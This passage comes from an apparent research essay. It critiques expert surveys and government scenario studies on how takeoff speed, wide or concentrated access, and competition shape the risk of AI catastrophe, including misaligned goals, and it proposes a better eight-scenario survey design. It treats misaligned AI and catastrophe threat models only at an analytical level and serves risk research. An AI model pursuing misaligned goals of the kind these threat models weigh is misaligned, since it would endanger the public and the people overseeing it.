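Speed changed the ratings almost twice as much as distribution did, and competition changed them slightly more than speed. This is evidence against the view that distribution predicts overall danger better than speed. It doesn't settle which better predicts the risk shares, because respondents rated how bad each condition would be, not which danger it would make most likely. The survey also received only 42 responses on impact, some from people with basic knowledge of the field.

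The survey also cannot show how speed and concentration interact. Respondents rated each condition independently, and Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings to score combinations. A fast takeoff with wide access, for instance, scores 0.64 because that is the average of 0.88 and 0.40. If wide access were harmless in a slow takeoff but disastrous in a fast one, the averaged scores would not show it.

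The survey form, *AI Alternative Futures*, is still a useful starting point for a better study. It offers three levels of distribution, from open access to concentration in one group, and takeoffs lasting from hours to decades. A new version would need to separate takeoff speed from competition, because one of the takeoff options includes a competitive race. It would also need to separate accidents from misaligned goals, which the form puts in the same category.

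Other surveys leave out even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about general progress over the next five years, not takeoff. They disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be best, and about 27% chose the current speed. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks the probability of an AI catastrophe into four parts and says that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate them. Two experts could therefore give the same total probability but disagree completely about how a catastrophe would happen.

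Scenario studies can hold speed fixed more easily. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) treats capability and distribution as separate uncertainties. AI progress slows by the same amount in two of its five scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but access is much wider in "Open Frontier". Security measures contain most harms in "Slow Burn", while many harms are hard to contain in "Open Frontier".

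This fits the claim about lag, but it's weak evidence because the planners also made adoption wider and cooperation weaker in "Open Frontier". They also chose the level of security in each scenario rather than predicting it from the level of access. The only scenario with a very fast takeoff has narrow distribution, so one with a fast takeoff and wide access would be a useful addition.

A better survey would describe eight futures, one for each combination of a 6- or 36-month takeoff, a 1- or 12-month margin and a 3- or 18-month lag, with alignment equally difficult in all of them. For each future, experts would estimate the total risk of catastrophe and then divide 100 points among the sources. Researchers could then compare pairs of futures that differ in only one variable. If changing the takeoff moved more points between sources than changing the margin or the lag did, experts would be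 rejecting the claim. They could be wrong, but the survey would still show whether they disagree about how the distribution of capabilities affects risk or only about how fast takeoff will be.
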